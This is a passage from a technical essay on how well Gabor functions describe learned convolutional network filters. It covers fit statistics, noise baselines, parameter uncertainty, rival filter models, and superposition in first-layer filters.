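The 92.6% average doesn't measure how well Gabor functions describe the whole layer, because it covers only 48 of the 64 filters, and those were chosen for their high correlation with the fits. The other 16 must have scored lower, and a least-squares fit should not correlate negatively with its filter, so the mean for the whole layer lies somewhere between 0.69 and 0.93. If the 16 averaged 0.6, for example, it would be 0.84. Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge that some of the filters have more complex shapes, neither Gaussian nor Gabor-like. They needed orientations to study the connections between filters,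 so it made sense to leave out filters without a clear one.

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Learning vector representation of local content and matrix representation of local motion*, fitted every unit and mention no exclusions. Their model is a single layer of linear filters, 16 pixels square, trained on pairs of images in which the second is a slightly deformed copy of the first. The mean r² was 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.04. When they trained the model on band-pass images, which lack the coarsest and finest detail, the mean fell to 0.83 and the standard deviation rose to 0.12. These means correspond to correlations of about 0.98 and 0.91, so the 0.926 from the 48 selected filters falls between them. Changing only the training images raised the unexplained share of the variance from 4% to 17%, so it is risky to treat any one of these numbers as typical of learned filters.

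Some studies use the fit to decide which units to keep. Singer and colleagues counted a unit as a possible simple cell if its profile correlated with the fitted function above 0.4, so a unit could pass with 84% of the variance unexplained. The low threshold is partly justified because they applied the test to later layers, whose profiles they had to estimate from 100,000 responses to random noise. Estimation noise lowers the correlation even when the underlying profile is a perfect Gabor function. Before the test, they also dropped 402 of the 700 units in these layers for responding too weakly to gratings. The remaining units may well be Gabor-like, but the threshold is too low to support precise statements about their phases or widths.

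*Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* used a stricter test for its spiking model, a fit error under 10%, and 369 of the 400 excitatory neurons passed. This result is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the model also learned round blobs without orientation, and a Gabor function can fit these if its stripes are too wide to show, so passing the test does not mean a profile is striped. Second, the profiles were enlarged from 16 × 16 to 160 × 160 points by bilinear interpolation before the fit. Interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, which cuts the variance of independent pixel noise to about 4/9 but hardly affects broad stripes. A profile with 20% noise would end up with roughly 10%.

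Excluding filters can also bias the distribution of fitted parameters. Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes (2012), in *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing*, discarded filters at the edge of the patch, where the cut-off distorts the pattern, and filters with a fitted envelope narrower than 0.3 pixels. As they note, their plot of envelope shapes therefore shows too few small filters. They also plotted the whole distribution of fit errors, which is more informative than the mean. The mean error shifted as they changed a setting of the model, and they attributed the shift to the filters getting smaller. A layer's mean error can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with how Gabor-like its filters are.

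Recent fits to networks that predict the activity of real neurons show that a better fit does not necessarily mean a better network. Deng and colleagues trained networks to predict how neurons in mouse V1 respond to photographs, training ten networks of each kind from different random starts. They fitted a Gaussian, a difference of two Gaussians and a Gabor function to each 9 × 9 first-layer filter in each of two colour channels, a total of 96 filters per network. Many filters of the plain network were noisy. Adding a step that divides each unit's output by the activity around it raised R² for the Gaussian and the difference of Gaussians, but not for the Gabor function, and these networks predicted the neurons no better than the plain one. Batch normalisation improved prediction without improving the fits.

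### What noise would score

A function with many parameters can fit any filter well if the filter has few weights. As a rough guide, a function with eight parameters that enter linearly, fitted to n independent random weights, accounts on average for 8/n of the sum of their squares.

| Size | Where | 8/n | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | VGG-16 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | ConvNeXt V2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
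| 7 × 7 | Bertoni and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 11 × 11 | AlexNet | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 16 × 16 | Gao and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 41 × 41 | Singer and colleagues, second layer | 0.005 | 0.07 |

So a correlation of 0.4 is far above chance for a 41 × 41 profile but meaningless for a 7 × 7 filter. The mean of 0.926 that Bertoni and colleagues found is well above what noise would produce at 7 × 7, but it would mean very little at 3 × 3. ConvNeXt V2, a more recent convolutional network, is nearly as hard to judge as VGG-16 because its first layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 pixel patches. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) instead models the network's 7 × 7 filters, which belong to later layers and act on the output of the first.

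The table is only a guide. Six of the Gabor function's parameters enter nonlinearly, and the search picks the best of many patterns, so the score on noise is often higher than the table's values. Bounds on the parameters lower it. The only safe way to find the score on noise is to run the identical procedure on control filters, including the starting values and any selection. Someone who keeps the best 48 of 64 trained filters should also keep the best 48 of 64 random ones.

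One way to make random filters for comparison is to shuffle the weights within each trained filter, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. Singer and colleagues did this to their whole model, and only about 1% as many units then met their criteria for simple cells. Those criteria included orientation tuning and sensitivity to the phase of a grating, so the result tests all the criteria together, not just the 0.4 cutoff. Shuffled filters are a weak comparison, though, because trained filters tend to be smooth, and almost any smooth pattern a few pixels wide looks a little like a Gabor function. A harder and fairer comparison is noise blurred until neighbouring weights are as similar as in the trained filters.

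Comparing a trained network's filters with those of an untrained copy shows what training added. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) does this for a small network trained on colour CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classses). Instead of fitting Gabor functions, it scores each filter by dividing the highest peak in its Fourier spectrum by the spectrum's mean. The filters scored 1.99 ± 0.52 after ordinary training and 1.73 ± 0.45 with random weights, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Training raised the network's accuracy from 10% to 75%, so the network learned the task with filters that were hardly more Gabor-like than noise. The trained filters looked like patches of opposing colours. The score is crude, since a blob also has a spectral peak, but 1.99 would be impossible to interpret without the score for random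 filters.

### Rival functions, penalties and repeated starts

A fit that beats noise shows that a filter has structure, but another function may capture that structure equally well. For example, Bertoni and colleagues' network has a single 11 × 11 filter in front of the other 64. They fitted it with a round spot with a surround of opposite sign, whose shape depends on one number, its width. The correlation was 93.67%. This fit described 121 weights with one number as well as the Gabor fits described 49 weights with eight, so it is a far more compact description.

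The fairest rival has as many parameters as the Gabor function. When the numbers differ, one can charge for the extra ones. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this for n weights and k parameters:

```
AIC = n · ln( E / n ) + 2k
```

The function with the lower value is the better choice. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* uses the criterion to compare Gabor functions that have curved stripes with other descriptions of what visual neurons respond to. The curved Gabor functions score better in every visual area the paper covers.

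For a first-layer filter, a natural comparison is between the Gabor function and an elongated Gaussian blob, which needs six parameters (no f or φ). AIC favours the Gabor function if its two extra parameters lower E by more than a fraction 1 − exp(−4/n), which is 3% for an 11 × 11 filter, 8% for 7 × 7 and 36% for 3 × 3. A standard correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). With eight parameters and the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter, the denominator is zero, and nine weights are too few for fitting the full function anyway. AIC also assumes that the residuals at different pixels are independent. In a smooth filter they aren't, so n overstates the evidence and the penalty is too small. Interpolating the profiles makes this much worse, because 160 × 160 points computed from 16 × 16 contain no more information than the original 256.

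Deng and colleagues took the highest R² of their three functions for each filter. They wanted to know whether a filter has any of the shapes common in early vision, and this method answers that, but it cannot show that the filter is a Gabor function. Comparing their Gabor and Gaussian fits can also reveal failed searches. As *LGN-CNN* notes, the Gabor function becomes a Gaussian when f = 0, so the best Gabor fit to a filter must have at least as high an R² as any Gaussian fit, provided that both or neither include a constant. If the Gabor fit has a lower R², the search did not find the best parameters.

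Repeating the fit from different starting points catches failures of this kind more generally. Lörincz and colleagues ran each fit from 20 random starting points and kept the best result. If one start in five leads to the best minimum, the chance that all 20 miss it is about 1%. If only one in ten does, the chance is 12%, so 20 random starts may not be enough for difficult filters, and it is better to take starting values from the Fourier transform. The other runs are also worth keeping, because if several reach almost the same E with different parameters, the filter does not determine those parameters.

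### Parameters that a good fit leaves open

Suppose a 7 × 7 filter really is a Gabor function with vertical stripes, f = 0.05, σx = 2.5 and φ = 0°. Its wavelength is 20 pixels, so the patch shows only the top of one light bar. Near the centre, both the carrier and the envelope fall off with the square of the distance, and the sum of the two effects depends only on

```
1/σx² + 4π²f²
```

Setting f to zero and σx to 1.97 leaves this sum unchanged. The resulting blob has no stripes, yet it accounts for 99.96% of the filter's squared weights (99.7% in the middle row after removing the mean). Nobody could recover the wavelength from real, slightly irregular weights. The range from −2σx to +2σx covers most of the envelope, so the number of cycles under it is about 4σx · f, which is 0.5 here. When this number is below about 1, the fitted f is unreliable.

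It is similarly hard to determine the amplitude A and frequency f separately for an edge with a long wavelength. Close to the centre, A · sin(2πfx) is nearly A · 2πf · x, so halving f and doubling A barely changes the fitted filter. The usual sign of this problem is a fitted amplitude many times larger than the biggest weight.

A round blob has no orientation, so every θ gives the same E. Very small filters are an extreme case. With an envelope of 0.3 pixels, the limit that Lörincz and colleagues set, the weights one pixel from the centre are at most 0.4% of the envelope's peak, so the filter is a single dot and its f, θ and φ are all arbitrary.

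Phase can be uncertain even when the stripes are perfectly clear, because φ shifts with the fitted centre, as it did in the row of seven weights. For vertical stripes, the phase of the carrier at the middle of the patch is φ − 360° · f · x0, with x0 measured from that middle:

| x0 | φ | Phase at the middle of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40° | −40° |
| 0.16 | −25° | −39° |
| 0.5 | +5° | −40° |

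The weights determine the quantity in the last column well. It gives the position of the stripes, but not whether the filter is symmetric, because that depends on the centre of the envelope. If x0 is uncertain by 0.3 pixels and f is 0.25, then φ is uncertain by 27°, more than half the 45° between a pure bar and the usual boundary with edges.

The fitted widths become uncertain when the envelope extends beyond the patch. Gao and colleagues report that their fitted filters pass frequency ranges of 0.12 to 4.67 octaves, with most between 0.5 and 2.5 (an octave is a doubling of frequency). If bandwidth is measured at half the maximum response, as is usual, 0.12 octaves requires σx · f = 4.5. For vertical stripes, which need a wavelength above 2 pixels, σx would then be more than 9 pixels, but the patch reaches only 8 pixels from its centre. Diagonal stripes can be finer, but σx would still be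 more than 6 pixels. Most of such an envelope lies outside the patch, where there are no weights. At the other extreme, 4.67 octaves corresponds to σx · f = 0.2, or 0.8 of a cycle under the envelope. The mean r² is 0.96 even though the fits include both extremes.

### Reporting the uncertainty

The standard errors that `curve_fit` and similar routines report are calculated from how sharply E rises around its minimum. They are convenient when the fit is well-behaved, but misleading in the cases above, where E is nearly flat around the minimum or has a curved valley. The calculation also assumes that the residual is random noise, but in a trained filter it is often a real pattern that a Gabor function cannot fit.

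A slower method works better. Fix the parameter in question at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and note the range over which

```
E  ≤  E_min · ( 1 + 4/(n − 8) )
```

When a few dozen weights or more are left over, this gives roughly a 95% interval if the residuals are independent. The permitted rise in E is about 10% for a 7 × 7 filter and 3.5% for an 11 × 11 one. In the example with the 20-pixel wavelength, suppose irregularities leave 1% of the squared weights unexplained. Changing f from 0.05 to 0 then raises E by about 4%, so the interval for f includes zero and the data are compatible with no stripes.

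| Parameter | Warning sign | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| θ | E stays within the limit at every angle | "No orientation"; otherwise an interval that wraps round at 180° |
| f | 4σx · f below about 1 | An upper limit |
| φ | Wide interval for the centre | φ with its interval, refitting the centre each time, plus the phase at the middle of the patch |
| σx, σy | Width comparable to the distance from the centre to the edge | A lower limit |
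| A | Far larger than the largest weight | The largest value of the fitted pattern inside the patch |

It makes sense to apply these signs to each parameter separately. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) does something similar for networks that predict activity in mouse V1. It fits curves to each unit's responses to gratings and stores separate quality flags for spatial frequency and contrast. Its minimum R² of 0.10 is very lenient, but a unit that fails on one property can still count for the other. Similarly, a round blob in a first layer would be included in the average R² and the count of filters, and excluded only from the histogram of orientations.

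## Learned filters that have another shape

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014, has 64 first-layer filters of 7 × 7 pixels. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI sorted them by hand in 2020. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of their work, 85% are either Gabor-like filters or colour-contrast filters, which compare one colour with another. About ten filters are neither.

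Olah and colleagues found InceptionV1's first-layer filters messier than those of other models, even within the two families. They suspected that the training signal had reached the first layer only weakly, since InceptionV1 is older than batch normalisation and Adam (a training method that adapts the step size for each weight), both of which make deep networks easier to train. They also warned that their families might be "somewhat arbitrary".

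### What a Gabor fit makes of them

A fitting routine returns eight numbers for any filter, and for several of the shapes below the numbers look quite reasonable.

| Kind of filter | What it looks like | What the fit tends to return | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour contrast | One colour beside its near-opposite, or one colour all over | Noise if fitted to brightness; a low f if fitted to the main colour pattern | The three channels nearly cancel |
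| Round blob | A single spot | f near zero, any θ | E hardly changes with θ |
| Centre-surround | A spot inside a ring of opposite sign | A short bar with flanks, any θ | E hardly changes with θ; two patches remain in the residual |
| Checkerboard | Signs alternate from pixel to pixel | f near 0.71, θ of 45° or 135° | f at its upper limit |
| Noise | No pattern | Anything | R² no better than for shuffled weights |
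| Near zero | Almost blank | A tiny A, the rest arbitrary | Squared weights far below the layer's average |
| Corner | One quadrant differs from the other three | A diagonal edge or an off-centre blob | A large residual with a clear shape |
| Cut-off grating | Stripes that run up to the border | Very large σx and σy | R² is high, but the widths have no upper limit |

For a colour filter, it helps to compute how much of it a brightness fit can see at all:

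```
grey share = Σ (w_R + w_G + w_B)² / [ 3 · Σ (w_R² + w_G² + w_B²) ]
```

Suppose a filter has red, green and blue weights of 1, 0.2 and −1 on its left half and the exact negatives on its right half, so that it compares orange with blue. Its grey share is 0.7%, so a Gabor function fitted to its brightness could reach an R² of 0.99 and still describe less than a hundredth of the filter. A Gabor function with a low frequency and a phase near 90° fits the filter's main colour pattern reasonably well. Whether such a filter counts as an exception therefore depends on whether one fits its brightness or its main colour pattern. A filter with one colour all over has no orientation under either method.

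Responses also show that many first-layer units have more to do with colour than with stripes. MIT CSAIL compared where each of 96 first-layer units responded strongly with where people had labelled a colour, texture or object. Thirteen units matched a label, six of them for colours, six for textures and one for sky. The matches were weak, and the best had an overlap of only 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement.

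Centre-surround filters are the easiest to mistake for Gabor functions. Take the profile

```
h(r) = (1 − r²/2s²) · exp( −r²/2s² )
```

where r is the distance from the centre and s sets the size. A Gabor function can put its dark flanks on two sides of the spot but not all the way round. The best one has σx ≈ 1.2s, σy ≈ 0.6s and f ≈ 0.19/s, and it accounts for about 89% of the squared weights. This is a correlation of about 0.945, higher than the mean that Bertoni and colleagues reported for their 48 best filters. So a cutoff on the correlation would let through a filter with no orientation at all, and the fit would give it one. Repeated starts expose the problem because they end at different angles with practically the same E. The residual is also informative, as it contains the two parts of the ring that lie beyond the ends of the fitted bar.

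A Gabor function can fit a checkerboard of single pixels with an R² of 1. On the pixel grid, the checkerboard's alternating signs exactly match those of a cosine with f = 0.707 at either 45° or 135°, so both orientations fit equally well. At this frequency the weights determine only the product A · cos φ. With a stricter limit on the wavelength, like the one Livezey and colleagues set, the fitted wavelength stops at the limit and R² is poor. A checkerboard with squares two pixels wide is the sum of two diagonal gratings, and a single Gabor function can account for only about half of it.

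R² does not depend on a filter's strength, so even an almost blank filter gets a score. It is worth comparing each filter's sum of squared weights across the layer before looking at the fits, using the effective filters after batch normalisation.

*CNN Filter DB* (2022) has data on how common such filters are across whole networks, drawn from over 1.4 billion filters in hundreds of trained networks. It treats sparse, low-variance and random-looking filters as degenerate. Most differences between the networks came from such degeneration, while the structured filters were fairly similar across datasets and tasks. Networks with more capacity than their task needs have more sparse or near-duplicate filters, so an odd-looking filter may mean only that the network had more filters than it needed.

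Corner detectors are rare in first layers. InceptionV1 has them, but two layers later, where the network builds them from Gabor-like filters. A simple corner has the weight 3 in one quadrant and −1 in the other three. A diagonal edge with the weights 2, 0, 0 and −2 accounts for two thirds of the corner's squared weights, so the corner would pass a lenient test of Gabor fit.

A cut-off grating differs from a Gabor function only in its envelope. If its stripes are equally strong across the whole patch, a plain cosine with four parameters (A, θ, f and φ) describes it as well as the eight-parameter Gabor function does. The fitted centre is then meaningless, as is any phase measured from it.

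### Gaussian derivatives and differences of Gaussians

The main rival to the Gabor function comes from differentiating a Gaussian blob n times across the stripes:

```
G_n = A · ∂ⁿ/∂x′ⁿ  exp( −x′²/2σx² − y′²/2σy² )
```

The nth derivative of a Gaussian is a blob for n = 0, an edge for n = 1, and a bar with two flanks for n = 2. Each further derivative adds a lobe. For a given n the function has six parameters, because it does not use the Gabor function's frequency f and phase φ. The order n determines whether the pattern is symmetric. Together with the width σx, it also determines the frequency at which the response is strongest, √n/(2πσx) cycles per pixel.

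For edges and bars, Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives are nearly the same. A Gabor function with φ = 90° turns into the first derivative as f approaches zero and A grows to compensate. The second derivative is not an exact limit, but in a cross-section through the stripes, a Gabor function with an envelope 1.5 times as wide accounts for about 99% of it. The size of the residual can therefore distinguish the two functions only if the filter is very clean. For filters with only two or three lobes, the derivative is more practical because it has fewer parameters and gives a definite width, where the Gabor fit would return a very large amplitude and a meaningless frequency. The derivative also sums to zero for every n above 0, so it cannot respond to uniform brightness, and the Gabor function is better for bar-shaped filters that do.

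Gaussian derivatives are awkward for filters with more stripes, because the order n has to rise. *Frequency Learning for Structured CNN Filters* (Saldanha, 2021) tested this on artificial images of gratings at five frequencies, using small networks with 5 × 5 filters. When the filters were mixtures of derivatives up to order 2 with σ = 1, the network classified about 69% of the images correctly but misclassified every image at one of the five frequencies. Accuracy rose to about 92% when each filter was a single derivative with a learned order. This order can be fractional, because Saldanha interpolates between the two nearest whole-number derivatives. Ordinary filters with free weights reached 64%.

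Saldanha also argues that the frequency of a Gabor function is coupled to its scale, whereas the order of a derivative is not. This is true of Gabor families that tie f to σ, but in the eight-parameter form both are free. A derivative is more restricted than that form, because for a fixed order a wider filter always has a lower frequency.

Neither function suits a centre-surround filter. A difference of Gaussians does, because it subtracts a wide round blob from a narrow one:

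```
D = A_c · exp( −r²/2σc² )  −  A_s · exp( −r²/2σs² )
```

This function also has six parameters, including the position of the centre. Setting A_s to zero gives a plain blob, so the function covers both round shapes. It has no θ that could take an arbitrary value. The profile h above is the limiting case in which the two widths are almost equal.

### The Klein bottle and 3 × 3 filters

A 3 × 3 filter has too few weights for any of these functions. A model with fewer parameters comes from work on photographs. In 2008, Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues found that small patches of natural images cluster around a surface called a Klein bottle. Love, Filippenko and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Deep Learning*, describe the patches on this surface as edges, lines and the patterns in between. With coordinates running from −1 to 1 across the patch, one can write them as

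```
k(x, y) = A · [ cos φ · (1 − 2x′²)  −  sin φ · x′ ]        x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ
```

Like the Gabor function, this function is a light bar at φ = 0° and an edge at φ = 90°. It differs in having no envelope, a fixed low f, a parabola in place of the cosine, and a straight line in place of the sine. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) therefore treats these filters as a subset of the Gabor filters and names them "Gabor-Klein filters".

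The surface is a Klein bottle because, as with the Gabor function, (θ, φ) and (θ + 180°, −φ) describe the same pattern. The values of θ and φ can be laid out as a rectangle, with θ from 0° to 180° along one side and φ from 0° to 360° along the other. The two ends of the φ range are the same phase, so those edges join directly. The two ends of the θ range match only if one edge is flipped, because φ changes sign there. Joining the edges of a rectangle in this way makes a Klein bottle.

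The model has three parameters (A, θ and φ), or four with a constant. With the constant, a 3 × 3 filter has five more weights than the model has parameters, so a small residual is informative again. Fitted to random weights, the model would reach an R² of roughly 3/8 with the mean removed, compared with nearly 1 for the eight-parameter Gabor function. However, it can only describe patterns that are centred, all of the same width and as long as the patch. It also cannot fit a round spot, which needs curvature in both directions, because the formula has curvature in only one.

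Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, trained over a thousand networks on four image datasets and studied the shape of the set of filters in layers 1 to 13. In all the networks they found a circle of edges at every angle, which is the part of the Klein bottle with φ = 90°. Less often, they found a second circle that combined lines, edges and more complicated patterns. *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (2018) reports a first layer that contained three circles. One consisted of edges at every angle, and the other two consisted of horizontal and vertical patterns, each passing from edge to bar and back. The second layer of another network contained a "bullseye", which lies outside the Klein bottle.

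This kind of analysis concentrates on the densest regions of the set of filters. It shows that edges of all orientations are common, but not what share of the filters the model describes. A conventional fit of k to every 3 × 3 filter would measure that share.

Other researchers have used the Klein bottle to build networks. Love and colleagues and *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) describe layers whose filters are taken from a grid of points on the surface and stay fixed during training. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* proposes learning which regions of the surface the filters should come from.

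### Depthwise kernels

Many recent convolutional networks use depthwise kernels, filters that each act on a single channel of the previous layer's output. A separate step then mixes the channels. Each kernel is a single grid of numbers, so one can display a kernel from any layer as a greyscale image, unlike the filters in AlexNet's second layer.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million trained kernels of each of two sizes, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7. For each size they trained an autoencoder, a network that here compresses each kernel to a single number and then reconstructs the kernel from it. Varying this number produces a continuous series of patterns, which they divided into types by eye. They saw round centre-surround patterns, first and second derivatives of these, and crosses, mostly in both polarities. In ConvNeXt V2 the round patterns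 are the most frequent and the second derivatives the rarest. Crosses become more common with depth and make up almost all the recognised patterns in the last layer. The crosses resemble the sum of two crossed Gaussian ridges but are stronger in the middle.

The autoencoder could classify 97% of the kernels in the small version of ConvNeXt V2 and 95% in the small version of its predecessor, ConvNeXt, but only 57% in ConvMixer. A 7 × 7 kernel counted as classified if its correlation with one of 10,000 reconstructed patterns was above 0.7, which leaves up to 51% of the variance unexplained. These percentages do not measure how well a formula fits, because the patterns came from the autoencoder, and their resemblance to differences of Gaussians is a visual judgement.

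The results also do not cover first layers. Babaiee and colleagues excluded them because, they said, citing Krizhevsky and colleagues, these layers learn Gabor-like filters. But that observation was about AlexNet's overlapping 11 × 11 filters, while ConvNeXt starts with 4 × 4 filters that do not overlap.

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) later gave formulas for these patterns. It started from eight kernels to which an automated search had reduced those of ConvNeXt V2. The search replaced every kernel with the nearest scaled and shifted version of a candidate, and dropped candidates until accuracy began to fall. The paper models six of the eight as first derivatives of a slightly blurred image, all aligned with the rows or columns of the grid. Two of the six are centred, and the other four are narrower and sit about half a pixel off centre. The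 remaining two filters are a blob and a sharpening filter, which passes the image through and subtracts the blurring effect of a centre-surround pattern.

Lindeberg and colleagues made one check that needs no fitting. Treated as a distribution, the absolute values of a first Gaussian derivative have exactly twice as much variance across the edge as along it. The measured ratios for the two centred filters are 2.08 and 2.05. The ratios for the four narrow filters are far from 2, so those filters match the continuous formula less well, and Lindeberg and colleagues used differences between neighbouring pixels instead. The estimated widths are small, mostly between 0.5 and 1.1 pixels, and a Gabor fit to such a kernel could not determine f.

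Edge filters are a minority even in this network. Of its 6,624 kernels, 63% were closest to the blob, 14% to the sharpening filter and 23% to one of the six derivatives.

When Lindeberg and colleagues replaced all the kernels of the trained network with their eight idealised filters, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.8% to 65.7%. When they trained the rest of the network with the idealised filters in place, it reached 82.5%. So eight simple shapes are enough for the task, but the rest of the original network depended on details of the trained kernels that the idealised filters lack.

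### How architecture and training change the shapes

Bertoni and colleagues directly tested how architecture affects the first layer by retraining their network without the single centre-surround filter at the front. The layer behind it, which had contained only filters sharply tuned for orientation, now contained a mixture of these and round blobs. Whether a network has blobs among its Gabor-like filters can therefore depend on what comes before them.

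Some networks start with a stack of 3 × 3 layers. Three such layers in a row cover 7 × 7 pixels, so a pattern that would otherwise need one large filter can be spread over all three. The individual filters are often too small to show a full cycle of the wave. The autoencoder of Babaiee and colleagues did not work well on kernels of this size, so they grouped the kernels of MobileNetV3 with a simpler clustering method and again saw round patterns and edges.

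Vision transformers cut the image into patches that do not overlap, often 16 × 16 pixels, and apply several hundred patch-sized filters to each. At that size a filter has 256 weights per channel, which is plenty for a fit, but there is less reason to expect Gabor functions. A convolutional network usually applies a threshold to each filter's output, so the individual filter matters. A standard transformer has no threshold at that point and mostly forms new weighted sums of the outputs. Later weights could therefore largely undo any mixing of the filters during training, so a single filter may be an arbitrary blend. The principal components, the few patterns whose weighted sums come closest to all the filters, are safer to examine. They can look like clean gratings even when no single filter does, so a good Gabor fit to a component is weak evidence about the individual filters. Many patterns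 are also likely to be cut off at the patch borders, because the filters move only by whole patches and the layer needs separate filters for the same edge at different positions.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) compares the principal components of filters across layers, datasets and kernel sizes from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, and finds closely matching patterns throughout. Even a network trained on ImageNet with random labels had the same patterns, slightly distorted. Since random labels carry no information about what an image shows, this suggests that the patterns come mainly from the images and the architecture rather than the training task. However, two layers with the same principal components can still have quite different individual filters.

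Results from self-supervised training, which uses no labels, suggest the same. ConvNeXt V2 first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and its kernels fall into the same types as those of ConvNeXt, which learned from labels alone. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

A network's starting weights can affect the shapes of its filters after training. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvMixer for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) from ordinary random weights and again from differences of Gaussians and their derivatives. They could classify 57% of the kernels after the random start and 96% after the other, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.0%. They ran the experiment only once, but trained filters may be neat partly because they started that way. This is worth checking for any network that starts from Gabor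 functions.

Adversarial training trains a network on images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. If no pixel may change by more than ε, a filter's response can change by at most ε · Σ|w|, where w are the filter's weights. For a 7 × 7 edge filter with three columns of +1, one of 0 and three of −1, a change of one grey level per pixel shifts the response by up to 42. An edge of 50 grey levels produces a response of 1,050, so the disturbance is only 4% of the signal. The same pixel change can shift the response of a +1 and −1 checkerboard filter by 49, and photographs contain so little such detail that the disturbance can easily exceed the signal. One would therefore expect adversarial training to discourage checkerboards and very fine stripes in the first layer, and to have little effect on broad edges and blobs.

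## Filters that combine several patterns

Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Such a unit is deep in a network, and the many thresholds before it allow it to respond to any one of the three without responding most strongly to a mixture of them.

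A first-layer filter cannot do this, because it computes a single weighted sum before its threshold. Suppose two patches are equally strong and orthogonal (the products of their corresponding pixel values sum to zero), and each produces a response of 1. If we add them and scale the result back to the original strength, the response is 1.41. The filter therefore responds more strongly to the blend than to either patch. Among patches of equal strength, the one that produces the strongest response is proportional to the filter's weights.

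Negating a patch also negates the response, so the patch that inhibits a filter most is the negative of the one that excites it most. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, found roughly this in InceptionV1's first layer. If a unit's most exciting images had orange above black, its most inhibiting ones had black above orange. In late layers the two sets had no visible relation. People could learn to predict one set from the other for the first layer but not for later ones.

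Responding to many different images is not a useful criterion here. A 7 × 7 colour filter has 147 weights, and there are 146 independent ways to change a patch without changing the response, so even a perfect edge filter gives the same response to countless patches that look different. For a first-layer filter, "polysemantic" can mean three more specific things:

| What the filter combines | Example | Can a fit to the weights reveal it? |
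|---|---|---|
| Distinct patterns in the same weights | A vertical edge plus fine diagonal stripes | Yes, as a residual with a clear shape |
| Different patterns in different colours | A vertical edge in red, a horizontal edge in blue | Yes, if the fit keeps the colours apart |
| Several uses of one pattern | A clean vertical edge that later layers use for both fence posts and fur | No |

A good Gabor fit can show that a filter has one pattern, but not that later layers use the unit for a single purpose, because the filter's weights would be the same either way.

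### Superposition and other reasons for mixing

Filters might mix patterns because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units and spreads each feature over several units. Suppose three orthogonal patterns a, b and c of equal strength have to share two filters:

```
filter 1  =  a − 0.5 b − 0.5 c
filter 2  =      0.87 b − 0.87 c
```

If each pattern has strength 1, an image containing only pattern a produces the responses (1, 0), one containing only pattern b produces (−0.5, 0.87), and one containing only pattern c produces (−0.5, −0.87). These three points lie 120° apart. A later unit that detects pattern a can use filter 1 alone, because it receives 1 for pattern a and −0.5 for pattern b or c, and a threshold removes the −0.5. But if patterns a and b appear together, the responses are (0.5, 0.87), and the later units for both patterns receive about 0.5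 instead of 1. The arrangement works only if the patterns rarely occur together.

This example leaves out the threshold that usually follows a first-layer filter and removes its negative responses. To keep those responses, the network would need a copy of each filter with the opposite sign, giving four filters for three patterns. Superposition therefore saves fewer filters in a thresholded first layer than in this example.

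Mixed filters can also arise without superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists several other causes, including a simple rotation. If filter 1 is a + b and filter 2 is a − b, both are mixed, but the two units represent only two patterns. Half the sum of their responses gives the response to a, and half the difference gives the response to b. Later weights in a vision transformer can undo this kind of mixing.

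A layer full of mixed filters is not by itself evidence of superposition, because polysemanticity and superposition can change in opposite directions. Earlier work had found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes units more polysemantic because features have to spread over several units to survive. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowered their estimate of the number of features in small networks by up to 50%. They suggest that the redundant copies use up space that other features could have occupied.

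### How large a second pattern can hide

Suppose that a filter is the sum of two Gabor functions,

```
w = g + r · h        0 ≤ r ≤ 1
```

where g and h are orthogonal and have the same sum of squares, so r is the relative amplitude of the second pattern. The squared weights then add up to (1 + r²) · Σg². A fit that finds g exactly leaves r · h behind, so

```
R² = 1 / (1 + r²)
```

| Amplitude ratio r | R² | Correlation |
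|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 86% | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 0.98 |

The correlations assume that each pattern sums to zero. At r = 0.4, the correlation equals the mean that Bertoni and colleagues reported for their 48 best filters, so a filter with a sizeable second pattern would pass most correlation thresholds in use. Such a filter responds to h alone 40% as strongly as it responds to g. A negative constant b could keep that response below the activation threshold, but h would still raise or lower the response when it appeared with g.

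These values of R² are minimums, since the fit can adjust its width, frequency or centre to capture part of h as well. Patterns that overlap change the result further. If c is the cosine similarity between g and h, fitting g alone gives

```
R² = (1 + r c)² / (1 + 2 r c + r²)
```

Two round-enveloped bars of the size used earlier for AlexNet (f = 1/8, σx = σy = 2.5, φ = 0°) have c = 0.28 when they cross at right angles, because both are light in the centre. With r = 0.5, R² is then 85% instead of the 80% given by the simple formula, and the fitted amplitude of g is 14% too large. The simple formula holds for two edges (φ = 90°) that cross at right angles, because c = 0.

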